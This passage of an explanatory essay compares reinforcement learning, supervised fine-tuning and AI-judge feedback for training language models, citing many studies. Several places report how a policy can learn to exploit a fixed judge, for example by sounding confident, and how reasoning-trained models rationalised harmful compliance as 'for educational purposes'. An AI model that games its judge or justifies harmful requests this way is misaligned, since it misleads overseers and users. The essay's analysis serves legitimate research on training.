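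None of these experiments used an AI judge that scores whole answers. The argument about the advantage still applies to such a judge, since it also returns one number per answer. It is not yet known whether a rank-1 adapter would match full training when the judge makes systematic mistakes.

### Long tasks

The gap between the signals grows with the length of the answer, because a longer demonstration has more tokens while a pass-or-fail result still carries at most 1 bit. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the gap for models that reason at length by comparing RL with pretraining, which uses the same loss as SFT. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so that is the most a model can gain from each token at the start of pretraining. Once the model has learned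 which tokens are common and how context narrows the choice, about 3 bits per token remain.

For RL, Ord starts from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model that used between 12,000 and 23,000 tokens per competition problem, depending on the version. At that length, a pass-or-fail reward gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For software and research tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 used around a million tokens per attempt. The reward then gives less than 1 bit per million tokens, roughly three million times less than 3 bits per token.

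Those ratios are for very long answers to tasks that a program can check. Much of the work with AI judges involves short answers. At 1 bit per token, a 50-token demonstration summary carries 50 bits. A judge that compares two summaries of that length gives at most 1 bit for the 100 tokens sampled, so the demonstration carries about a hundred times as much information per token.

Ord also checks whether a model has the capacity to store all the information that pretraining offers. By rough estimates, GPT-4 had a trillion parameters and trained on ten trillion tokens, which gives about 3 bits of storage per token if each parameter takes up 30 bits. This matches the 3 bits of surprise per token, but it shows only that the model had room for the information, not that it absorbed it. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the capacity falls to 0.2 bits per token, which is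 still far above the RL ceiling for long tasks.

Partial credit could narrow the gap. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Meanwhile, rollouts have kept getting longer. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) says that a rollout often runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens and ends in a single reward, and examines why RL still improves language models as much as it does.

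## Whether more information means better learning

The number of bits in a training signal does not alone determine how much a model learns. RL with a single reward per answer provides few bits, but it can improve a capable model within a few hundred updates. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, used RL to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 100 puzzles that apply a chain of filters and calculations to a list of whole numbers. The reward was verifiable, 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. After 300 updates, average accuracy on 300 new puzzles had risen from 67.3% to 78.8%. The 19,200 rewards used in training carried at most 19,200 bits, or 2.4 kilobytes. SFT on the model's own correct answers to the same puzzles used 15.9 million tokens, counting repeats, and reached only 69.6%.

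### Useful bits and incidental ones

Morris and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain this. The few bits in a reward all concern success, while most of the bits in a demonstration concern details that don't affect it. SFT can't separate the useful bits from the rest, so the model has to learn to predict all of them. In RL, a detail unrelated to success appears about equally often in good and bad answers, so the updates that make it more likely roughly cancel those that make it less likely. The effect of useful details builds up over many samples.

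The arithmetic of GRPO shows this cancellation. Suppose that n of the G answers in a group succeed, and that some feature, such as a particular step, appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, point out that the update then favours the feature in proportion to

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

which is the share of successes that contain it minus the share of failures that do. Take eight answers, four of them correct. A stock opening phrase in two correct and two wrong answers scores 0, so the update leaves it alone. A useful check in three correct answers and one wrong one scores +0.5. A bogus step in two correct answers and three wrong ones scores −0.25, so it becomes less likely even though half the correct answers contain it.

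The hypothesis works best when the demonstrations come from another source, whose usual wording differs from the model's own. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics, RL with 120 trained parameters reached 95% and SFT reached 84%. But the SFT answers did not come from the model being trained, and the team notes that the results might change if the model had written them itself.

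Incidental wording also cancels out in SFT when the model trains on fresh samples of its own correct answers. If half of the model's answers open with "So" and the word is unrelated to correctness, about half of its correct answers will open with it too, and training on them won't change how often the model uses it. On average, one SFT step on such answers is the same as a policy-gradient step with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Subtracting a baseline lets RL use the wrong answers as well, which makes the step less noisy but doesn't change its average direction. If RL clearly beats SFT that trains on the model's own correct answers, something other than incidental wording must contribute, such as noise, old samples or the choice of problems.

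### Does RL beat SFT on the model's own successes?

In Chaudhry's experiment, RL outperformed SFT by 8.4 to 10.9 points on three sets of puzzles. The SFT runs used correct answers from 192 attempts per puzzle, sampled from the original model before training. Chaudhry tried nine settings for each SFT set and kept the best, but used a single untuned recipe for RL, so poor tuning of SFT probably doesn't explain the gap.

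The choice of problems is a more likely explanation. The original model solved 29.0% of the hard test puzzles, the SFT models solved 23% to 30%, and the RL models solved 41% to 58%. In the SFT set that mixed easy and hard puzzles, only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers were to hard ones, because the original model seldom solved them. RL drew each puzzle equally often but learned nothing from groups in which every answer got the same reward, so its training shifted towards puzzles that the model solved only some of the time.

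Training on old samples also accounted for some of SFT's deficit. When Chaudhry ran SFT in three rounds, each on new answers from the latest model, it closed 3.2 points of RL's 10.9-point lead on one test set. That share is uncertain because testing the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, sampled new answers throughout training and found a much smaller gap. They used about 860,000 mathematics problems, again with a verifiable reward, and averaged the scores over three benchmarks.

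| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 23.6% |
| SFT on its own correct answers, resampled in every round | 52.3% |
| The same, with a correction for slightly old samples and a limit on each update | 56.1% |
| GRPO | 56.3% |

Training on correct answers alone improved faster for about the first 100 rounds but then fell behind, which the team attributes to the model's answers becoming less varied. Most of GRPO's advantage over a simpler policy-gradient method came from ignoring problems where every attempt failed. The small gap is consistent with what Hou and colleagues found when they gave SFT as many rollouts as RL.

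Abdulsalam and colleagues found a lasting gap between SFT and RL even though their SFT runs also used fresh samples. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols under known rules, which let them check every step. The verifiable reward depended only on the format and the final symbol. The model could solve hard problems within the length limit only by combining several legal steps into one. SFT on successful answers improved faster at first, then levelled off, while RL kept improving. The SFT model took many more illegal shortcuts than the RL model because it copied every step of successful answers, including illegal ones that happened not to spoil the final result.

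The published comparisons suggest that RL can learn more than SFT from the same successes, but much of this advantage may disappear when SFT keeps sampling from the current model. All these experiments used verifiable rewards. With an AI judge, the contrast between successes and failures is only as reliable as the judge's verdicts, and training would make faulty steps that the judge rates highly more common.

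### What a coin toss can do

Chaudhry's results also suggest why so few bits were enough. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, the original model already solved 98% of them. RL didn't increase that figure, but it made a single attempt much more reliable. (This isn't true of every task. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' symbol problems, RL solved types on which the original model had failed in all 1,024 attempts.)

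Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested an extreme case in which the reward carried no information about correctness. They took versions of OLMo-2 7B saved at different points in its training and ran RL on synthetic arithmetic problems, rewarding answers either for being correct or at random, by the toss of a fair coin. Neither reward helped versions saved early in pretraining. For the version saved at the end of the main pretraining phase, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from a start of 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. For a version saved shortly into the next phase, which used more selective data, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points from 13.5%.

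Four of the eight runs behind that last average finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four averaged about 17% at most. Swapping heads and tails would reverse every advantage, so on average coin tosses don't push the model in any particular direction. Each run still drifts in some direction, and if the model almost has a skill, some drifts make that skill dependable.

The prompt helps determine which skills the drift can affect. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens, leaving no problem to solve. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real test questions. When they removed the instruction, no run scored above 23%.

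Choosing the best run requires only a little knowledge of the right answers. Mao and colleagues prove that a choice among N finished candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits, the number needed to identify one of them. Picking the best of eight coin-toss runs therefore supplies at most 3 bits about correctness, yet it raised this model's score from 13.5% to 77.5%. One bit would be enough to choose between a good candidate and a poor one. The bound applies only to the information in the choice, not to how much better the chosen candidate is.

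It also leaves out the information used to choose a starting point. This checkpoint had the largest average gain from coin tosses, 26.8 points, among twelve from the same phase. Only three of the twelve gained more than 10 points on average, and the worst lost 11.8. The training data in that phase included similar arithmetic problems. Chaudhry's single coin-toss run fell from 67.3% to 47.7%. Random rewards are therefore a poor training method, but they show that an improvement can be far out of proportion to the information in the reward.

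A small amount of feedback can also move the policy far in the wrong direction. A judge that picks one of eight answers conveys at most 3 bits, but if it consistently picks the most confident-sounding answer, it can change the policy as much as a judge that consistently picks the best one.

### A teacher that grades every token

Several methods carry more information than a verdict while still training the model on its own attempts. In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades each token of the student's own answer. A common version, which *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) sets out, gives the token y_t the reward

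r_t = log π_T(y_t | x, earlier tokens) − log π_θ(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

where π_T is the teacher and π_θ the student. In the apples problem, the student gave "4" a probability of 50% and "5" a probability of 30%. If the teacher gives them 95% and 1% (invented figures), writing "4" earns +0.64 and writing "5" earns −3.40. The student learns exactly where it went wrong, which a reward for the whole answer can't show. The method requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, in its usual form, a shared vocabulary.

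*SRPO* (2026) states that such methods match RL that uses a single final reward, with 10 to 100 times fewer updates. But faster learning from a teacher doesn't guarantee a better final model. In Gernitis's small experiment, a model trained on a teacher's signal for every token was less accurate than one trained on a program's check of the final answer. In *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade*, the student improved more when the teacher stopped grading partway through each answer.

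One reason is that the teacher's grades measure agreement with the teacher, not success. Suppose the student ends the sentence after "Alice has 4 apples" with a full stop. If the student gave the full stop a probability of 60% and the teacher gave it only 10%, it gets a grade of −1.79 even though the answer is correct, so the signal again depends on incidental wording. The teacher's grades may also be unreliable on text it would never have written. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* reports that the teacher's grades become less reliable further into the student's answer.

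*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) proposes weighting each token the teacher suggests by its advantage, meaning how much the token would change the student's expected reward. A comma and a full stop after the right number lead to equally correct answers, so both would have a weight of about zero, while "4" in place of "5" would have a large one. In terms of Morris and colleagues' hypothesis, the weighting keeps the bits about success and discards the rest. But estimating the advantage requires letting the student finish its answers and scoring the results.

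### Written critiques

A judge can also explain in words what is wrong with an answer. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B attempt a task, receive a critique from the much larger Qwen3-235B, and try again. The aim was to improve first attempts made without any critique, because users usually want a good answer the first time.

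In self-distillation, the model learns to give the improved second answer in response to the original prompt. Each second answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If two of eight first attempts were correct and all eight second attempts are, each second attempt has an advantage of 0.75. GRPO would compare the second attempts only with one another, giving each an advantage of 0, so the model would learn nothing when the critiques have worked best.

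In feedback modelling, the model is trained with ordinary RL and also with an SFT loss for predicting the text of the critique. The table shows first-attempt results. A program supplied the reward for the puzzles and mathematics, and an AI judge supplied it for the stories.

| Task | Before training | RL on the reward alone | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
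| Shortest Path (route puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, scored from 1 to 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains were largest on puzzles the model could hardly solve at first, where it seldom earned a reward but a critique could still explain each failure. Ordinary RL over both attempts, with the critique in the prompt, taught the model to use a critique but not to do without one, and it did no better than RL without critiques on the two puzzles in the table.

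The content of the critiques mattered. Self-distillation did much worse when Song and colleagues replaced them with only a statement of whether the answer was correct. But a critique from a model as large as Qwen3-235B can also include an explanation of how to solve the problem, which makes it partly a demonstration. None of the main baselines trained the student on Qwen3-235B's own solutions, so the results don't show that critiques are better than demonstrations from the same model.

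The results for feedback modelling also count against the hypothesis that incidental bits get in the way. Feedback modelling trains the model to predict every word of a critique, most of which could have been phrased differently, yet it beat RL on the reward alone in every task. Extra bits can evidently help even when some of them are incidental, at least when training also includes a reward for success.

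Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, used critiques differently. They used RL to train a small Gemini model to write instructions for a larger one. Showing the small model past instructions with critiques of their results made training up to 2.4 times faster, but the final gains were modest. The critiques were based on comparing the larger model's answers with known correct ones, so they were probably more accurate than those of a judge without the correct answers.

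### Rubric scores

Suppose a judge checks eight answers to Lambert's museum request against a rubric of ten criteria. Two answers meet four criteria, two meet five, two meet six and two meet seven. If only meeting all ten earned a reward, every answer would get 0 and the policy would learn nothing from GRPO. If the reward is instead the number of criteria met, the advantages for the four pairs are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so the policy can improve before any of its answers meets all ten.

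But an answer with six vividly described artifacts may get the same total score as one with exactly five dull ones, and the policy gets no information about what to fix in each. The choice of criteria also determines how much each quality counts. With three criteria about style and one about accuracy, style counts three times as much as accuracy.

More detailed scores don't always improve the result. In Gernitis's experiment, scoring each reasoning step gave lower accuracy than checking only the final answer. A training method can also fail to use the extra information in a better judge's scores. This may have happened in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text*, where DPO used only the best and worst answers.

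### Getting more out of an AI judge

An AI judge could supply all of these signals, so a developer who asks only for a preference may miss most of what it could contribute. But the extra detail can be wrong in ways that a program's verdict can't, as the critiques in *Constitutional AI* often were. If the judge scores longer answers more generously on every criterion, a ten-part rubric repeats that error ten times.

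Self-distillation offers some protection against bad critiques, because the critique only helps the model find a new answer and the reward determines whether training reinforces it. Bad advice usually produces a bad second attempt, and if that attempt scores below the average first attempt, training makes it less likely. This works if the reward comes from a program or from a judge whose weaknesses differ from the critic's. If the same judge writes the critique and sets the reward, an answer may score well because it follows the judge's mistaken advice.

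Song and colleagues' writing results are consistent with this problem. On LitBench, self-distillation scored 2.0 points higher than RL on the reward alone. They also tested the same trained models on WritingBench, with GPT-4.1-mini as the evaluator, and the lead was 0.8 points. WritingBench covers many kinds of writing besides stories, so the lead may have been smaller only because the tasks were unfamiliar. But part of the LitBench lead may also have come from learning a particular judge's preferences.

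## When imitation leads to memorisation

In SFT, a model can lower its loss on the demonstrations without getting better at the task, even though there is no judge whose preferences it could learn to exploit. It may memorise the training answers and fail when the task changes slightly. It may also copy the teacher's style without gaining the teacher's ability, or learn to assert facts that it does not know. Researchers call all of these overfitting, although they have different causes and remedies.

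### Wording, style and facts

The usual sign of memorisation is that the loss keeps falling on the training answers while the validation loss, measured on answers kept out of training, rises. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that the validation loss for OpenAI's InstructGPT began to rise after one epoch, or pass through the demonstrations. They trained for 16 epochs anyway, because further training improved both human ratings and reward model scores, and they used the reward model scores to choose the final SFT model.

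The measures can disagree because validation loss depends on the exact wording of one reference answer. Suppose that in the apples problem a model assigns "4" and "four" a probability of 50% each, and that after more training it assigns "4" 95% and "four" 5%. If a held-out answer uses "four", the loss on that token rises from 0.69 to about 3.0, although the model's answer is as good as before. When validation loss rises in this way, the model has become too sure of particular wordings, which may or may not do harm.

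When a model learns style without ability, the failure is harder to notice, because people who read its answers mistake the style for ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The models had learned to sound like ChatGPT, but in targeted tests they closed little or none of the gap to it on tasks that the demonstrations did not cover heavily.

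Copying the form of an answer can still help a model that already has the ability. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten examples with corrupted content were enough to improve reasoning substantially. The model can't have learned much mathematics from them, so the examples probably led it to write out its working.

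The third failure comes from a mismatch between the facts the teacher has learned and those the student has learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained a model to answer factual questions from memory and varied the share of questions whose answers it had not already learned. It learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and as it did, it made more mistakes about facts it had learned before. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage.

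A likely reason is that a demonstration with an unfamiliar fact also teaches the student to answer confidently when it lacks the relevant knowledge. The SFT loss lowers the probability of "I don't know" along with every other alternative to the demonstrated answer. A stronger teacher may make this worse, because more of its answers will rest on knowledge the student lacks.

### A new rule for the same cards

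Recent arguments about memorisation mostly go back to one comparison of SFT with RL, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which changed the rules of a task after training. In its card game, the model gets four cards and must write an equation that uses each value once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new values. With a king, a 6, a 4 and a 2, the equation 10 + 6 + 4 × 2 solves the training version. With the king at 13, the same pattern makes 27, so the model needs a different equation, such as 2 × 13 − 6 + 4.

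The other task was to follow written directions through a city. Training used compass directions such as "northeast", and the test used turns such as "slightly left". Both tasks had a text version and a version with images. Two further tests kept the rules but changed the images. One used red suits instead of black ones, and the other used cities around the world instead of New York.

The team first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of compute. The reward was verifiable, meaning that a program checked each answer. The program also returned a message, and the model could then revise its answer. The table gives the share of tasks solved, except in the two rows on directions, which give the share of individual steps that were correct.

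| What changed in the test | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, text only | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, with street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Colour of the suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL raised every score and SFT lowered every one, but SFT's drop in the last row may amount to a single route, since the percentages there match 3, 2 and 14 successes out of 18. SFT's 1.3% for directions in text is worse than random guessing among a handful of turns, so the model was probably still answering with compass directions. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but this result looks more like a failure to follow a changed instruction.

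*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes memorisation to a lack of variety in the training prompts. If every prompt has the same rule, a model can ignore the sentence that states it without increasing its loss. If some prompts count the king as 10 and others as 13, ignoring that sentence produces wrong equations, which raises the loss. Varying the prompts during SFT gave strong results on new versions of the instructions. Adding worked reasoning to the demonstrations also helped with harder problems, such as those with five cards instead of four, and combining the two methods matched or beat RL.

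Fixed prompts explain why SFT failed, but the RL model succeeded even though it also trained on only one rule. RL may have preserved more of the original model's ability to read instructions, as Shenfeld and colleagues' work on forgetting would predict. The chance to revise also mattered. When Chu and colleagues allowed ten attempts at the card game, RL raised the score under the new rule by 6.0 points, but by only 0.5 points when they allowed one. Much of RL's advantage in this game may therefore have come from learning to use the program's messages.

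With card images, SFT did worse than RL even when tested on the rule used in training, and ten more runs with other settings didn't fix this. The team suspects that SFT fitted the many arithmetic tokens at the expense of the few that name the cards. A loss that weights every token equally would have this effect.

RL needed some SFT first, but it could not repair the damage from too much. Without any SFT, the base model's output was so rambling that the program could find no answer to reward, and every RL run failed. When RL started from a model that had already had too much SFT, the model never regained the ability to handle the new rule, probably because almost none of its sampled answers followed that rule.

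### Copying answers from an RL-trained model

SFT on one demonstration per problem uses far fewer answers than RL, which samples several. Hou and colleagues therefore used as many answers for SFT as for RL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks in other subjects, including science, planning and common sense. RL used GRPO with a verifiable reward and sampled eight answers to each problem. The SFT answers came either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B.

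| Training | Answers used for SFT | Average outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | – | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | One per problem | 34.9 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's answers | One per problem | 38.7 |
| SFT on 70% RL-trained, 30% Qwen3-14B | One per problem | 40.1 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | About 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's answers | About 138,000 | 43.7 |
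| SFT on 90% RL-trained, 10% Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | 44.4 |

With enough answers from the right source, SFT generalised as well as RL. The evidence that it can do better is weak. The best mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL, but each average has a standard error of about 0.4, not counting variation between training runs. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half and scored only 0.1 points higher than RL.

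The source of the answers mattered more than their number. Moving from one answer per problem to 138,000 raised the average by 5.0 points with the RL-trained model's answers but by only 1.8 with Qwen3-14B's. So 90% of the best mixture came from the RL-trained model, and achieving that result also required the RL run.

Hou and colleagues don't report SFT on a similar number of answers from the original Qwen2.5-7B, the comparison that would best show whether SFT alone could have produced those answers. Related experiments suggest that it could have, in part. Xiong and colleagues' repeated rounds of SFT came close to GRPO, but Chaudhry's single round had few correct answers to hard problems to learn from. Hou and colleagues' result shows that SFT can pass on what a model discovered through RL, but not how much of it SFT could have discovered.

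About 71% of the 138,000 answers were wrong. Training on the 39,623 correct answers alone left the model slightly behind RL, and adding the 98,641 wrong ones closed the gap. The wrong answers likely helped because much of their intermediate reasoning was correct. Two AI graders judged it right or mostly right in 91% and 82% of the wrong answers they checked. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong answers with new correct ones made no clear difference, with an average of 43.4.

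Hou and colleagues think the extra answers helped by showing more ways to solve a problem. With the same amount of computation, training once on all the answers worked better than training repeatedly on fewer of them. An AI model also labelled the methods in each dataset and found 132 in the dataset with eight answers per problem and 101 in the dataset with one. This count is weaker evidence, because the team counted a method only if it appeared at least 100 times, which is more likely in a larger dataset.

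A proof for a very simple network supports the same idea. If a problem has K correct methods, RL learns all of them about equally, because each earns the same reward. SFT learns the common methods but can fail on a new problem that requires a method used in less than 1/K of the demonstrations. In practice, RL is less even, since Zhu and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers concentrates probability on a few of them.

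Some of SFT's apparent weakness may come from answer formatting rather than reasoning. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, far below what guessing would score on questions with up to ten options. It probably gave answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't parse. Without MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+, RL's lead over that model falls from 8.9 points to 3.0. Its lead over the SFT model trained on the RL-trained model's answers, also one per problem, falls from 5.1 points to 1.6.

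### More practice, better data and a stronger student

InstructGPT's raters preferred models that had been trained on the demonstrations many times, and newer work on reasoning also suggests that longer training can help. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning by Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with a correct final answer. After one epoch, Qwen3-14B-Base had improved a great deal at mathematics but little or not at all on many other tests, as earlier studies had found. With more training, several of those other scores fell at first, then rose above the base model's.

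Early in training, the model wrote very long answers that repeatedly pursued unproductive approaches. As its scores recovered, its answers became shorter and included more useful checking. Anyone testing the model before that recovery could therefore mistake half-finished learning for memorisation.

To separate the effect of repetition from that of the number of updates, the team fixed the number of updates at 640. Eight passes over 2,560 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while a single pass over all 20,480 gave 46.8%. Clear overfitting appeared only when the team combined 16 passes with a doubled learning rate that never decreased, and in that case even the mathematics scores fell.

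These results don't mean that long training is always safe. Yu and colleagues cite work by Jin and colleagues in which performance on unfamiliar tasks improved and then declined, the reverse of the pattern here, and suggest that the choice of tasks may explain the difference. Ren and colleagues also tested whether training on mathematics helps with science and programming, but they did not change the rules of a familiar task, so their models might still have failed a test like the one with the king.

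The kind of demonstration made a large difference. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B-Base after training on four datasets of about 20,000 examples. The first three use the same mathematics problems, and the fourth uses Countdown, a number game much like the card game above.

| Demonstrations | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
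| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-32B's final solutions only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-32B's reasoning and solutions | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Countdown, with Qwen3-32B's reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

The human solutions often skipped steps, and copying them damaged skills unrelated to mathematics. Training on Countdown, which contains no science or programming, improved the model's performance in both. The model seems to have learned habits it could use elsewhere, such as trying another approach and checking the result. SFT had made the model more rigid in Chu and colleagues' card game, but a narrow task doesn't have to produce narrow learning if the demonstrations show how to search for an answer.

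Not every model could use such demonstrations. When Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same data, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, but the smallest, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, gained little or got worse on every benchmark, including mathematics. It kept writing long answers without the benefit of longer reasoning, much as Gudibande and colleagues' models had copied ChatGPT's style.

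Better reasoning also came with weaker safety. Models trained on the full reasoning complied with harmful requests much more often than models trained on the solutions alone. Their reasoning often included a justification for complying, such as that the request was "for educational purposes".

Memorisation is hard to detect from the training loss. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1-0528 reached a much lower training loss than models trained on demonstrations from gpt-oss-120b, but generalised significantly worse. Removing solutions that kept branching into new approaches improved the results, so copying exploration may help only up to a point.

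Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same base model and problems, with the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. They don't claim a general advantage for SFT, because the total computation differed and GRPO depends heavily on its settings. SFT also trained on a stronger model's outputs.

### When the demonstrations are too hard

A correct example can still be bad for a particular student. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) sorted training examples for two vision-language models by difficulty. They sampled eight answers to each example and called it easy if all were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They then trained on equal amounts of each kind.

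One task was to name the object in a photograph. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on hard examples raised its accuracy on similar photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it by 14.1 points on artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. Training on medium-difficulty examples raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the photographs and 1.4 points on the renditions. The hard examples also produced the largest gradients, meaning they pushed hardest on the network's parameters. This is consistent with the SFT loss, which weights unlikely answers heavily.

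GRPO automatically skips such examples, because when all eight attempts fail it has nothing to compare. Lu and colleagues suspected that this filter explains much of RL's better generalisation, and tested this by filtering the SFT data. The averages below come from four tests with unfamiliar images or descriptions, two for naming objects and two for locating them.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Naming objects in familiar kinds of photograph | Average on unfamiliar tests |
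|---|---|---|
| SFT on all examples | 93.7% | 57.6% |
| GRPO on all examples | 90.8% | 59.5% |
| SFT on medium examples | 92.2% | 60.4% |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 91.4% | 61.1% |

The paper gives the last average as 62.1%, but the four scores behind it average 61.1%. Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the photograph data, and even a 5% share did noticeable damage. Hou and colleagues similarly found that their model generalised better outside mathematics when SFT left out problems the student had never solved during RL.

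However, filtering out the hard examples lowered the score on the familiar photographs by 2.3 points, and a developer who drops everything the model can't yet do gives up one of the main reasons for using demonstrations. The tasks here also mostly involved short labels. If a model can't recognise an object, a bare label gives it nothing to learn from except the image, whereas a worked solution might make a hard problem learnable.

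### What changes inside the network

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal activity of models after SFT and after RL. Both kinds of model were trained from the same base models on the same mathematics dataset, and RL rewarded correct final answers. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training, 76.1% after RL and 30.1% after SFT.

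The team compared the networks using sparse crosscoders, which describe the activity of several models with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If a feature matters for reconstructing the trained model's activity but not the base model's, training probably created it. SFT created many new features, most of them early in training, and removed some old ones. RL created fewer and kept changing which ones mattered most until near the end of training.

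The team then looked at questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong, and found a small set of features (50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger) that were more active in the RL model on all five general benchmarks. Switching these features off made the RL model fail on 14% to 46% of the questions. Amplifying them in the base model let it answer 12.5% to 55.6% correctly.

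The choice of questions exaggerates these effects. The base model had answered all of them wrong, so any disturbance to it could only raise its score, and random guessing on four or five options would score 20% to 25%. Several of the gains are no larger than that. The comparison of features is more convincing, but it doesn't isolate the training method, because SFT trained the model on a teacher's reasoning while RL trained it on its own. Demonstrations closer to the model's own writing might have changed the network less.

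### Which results apply to an AI judge

Every RL run in these comparisons used a verifiable reward, but the findings about SFT don't depend on that. In any pipeline that begins with demonstrations, including RLAIF, fixed prompts, poor solutions, examples far beyond the student's ability and a weak base model raise the risk of overfitting. Varied prompts, written reasoning, many different answers and sources close to the student lower it. More epochs can help or harm, depending on the learning rate and what the developer wants the model to do.

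The RL result is less certain to carry over to AI feedback. In the card game, a program rejects 10 + 6 + 4 × 2 whenever the king counts as 13. An AI judge might overlook the changed rule and reward the familiar equation, and RL would then strengthen the same habit SFT taught.

AI feedback could also remove the filter for hard examples. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong, and a judge gives four of them 3.0 out of 10 and the other four 3.1. GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by the spread of the scores, so the advantages are −1 and +1, as large as if half the answers had been perfect and half worthless. DPO has the same problem when a judge must choose between two wrong answers. The model would then learn from problems that would have been skipped with a verifiable reward, based on differences that may be noise.

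The KL penalty in RLAIF could also preserve a memorised rule, for the same reason it limited the student in Sharma and colleagues' bandit problem. If the SFT model almost never gives the right answer under a new rule, even the optimal policy under the penalty may rarely give it.

An AI judge might reduce invented facts more than SFT on a fixed set of answers, because only the judge can score the model's confident false answers below an admission of ignorance. For this to work, the policy's samples must sometimes include such admissions, and the judge must be able to check the fact, either from its own training or by looking it up.

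## How a model overfits to its AI judge

During RL, the policy has no reference answers to memorise. It writes new answers after every update, so chance wording in one answer has little effect on the next. But the judge usually stays the same. If it gives higher scores for a confident tone, it does so on every problem in every batch, and the policy can learn to sound confident just as it learns to solve the problems.

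Random errors do less harm. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that selecting answers for a high score then improves true quality by a fixed share of the gain in score:

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

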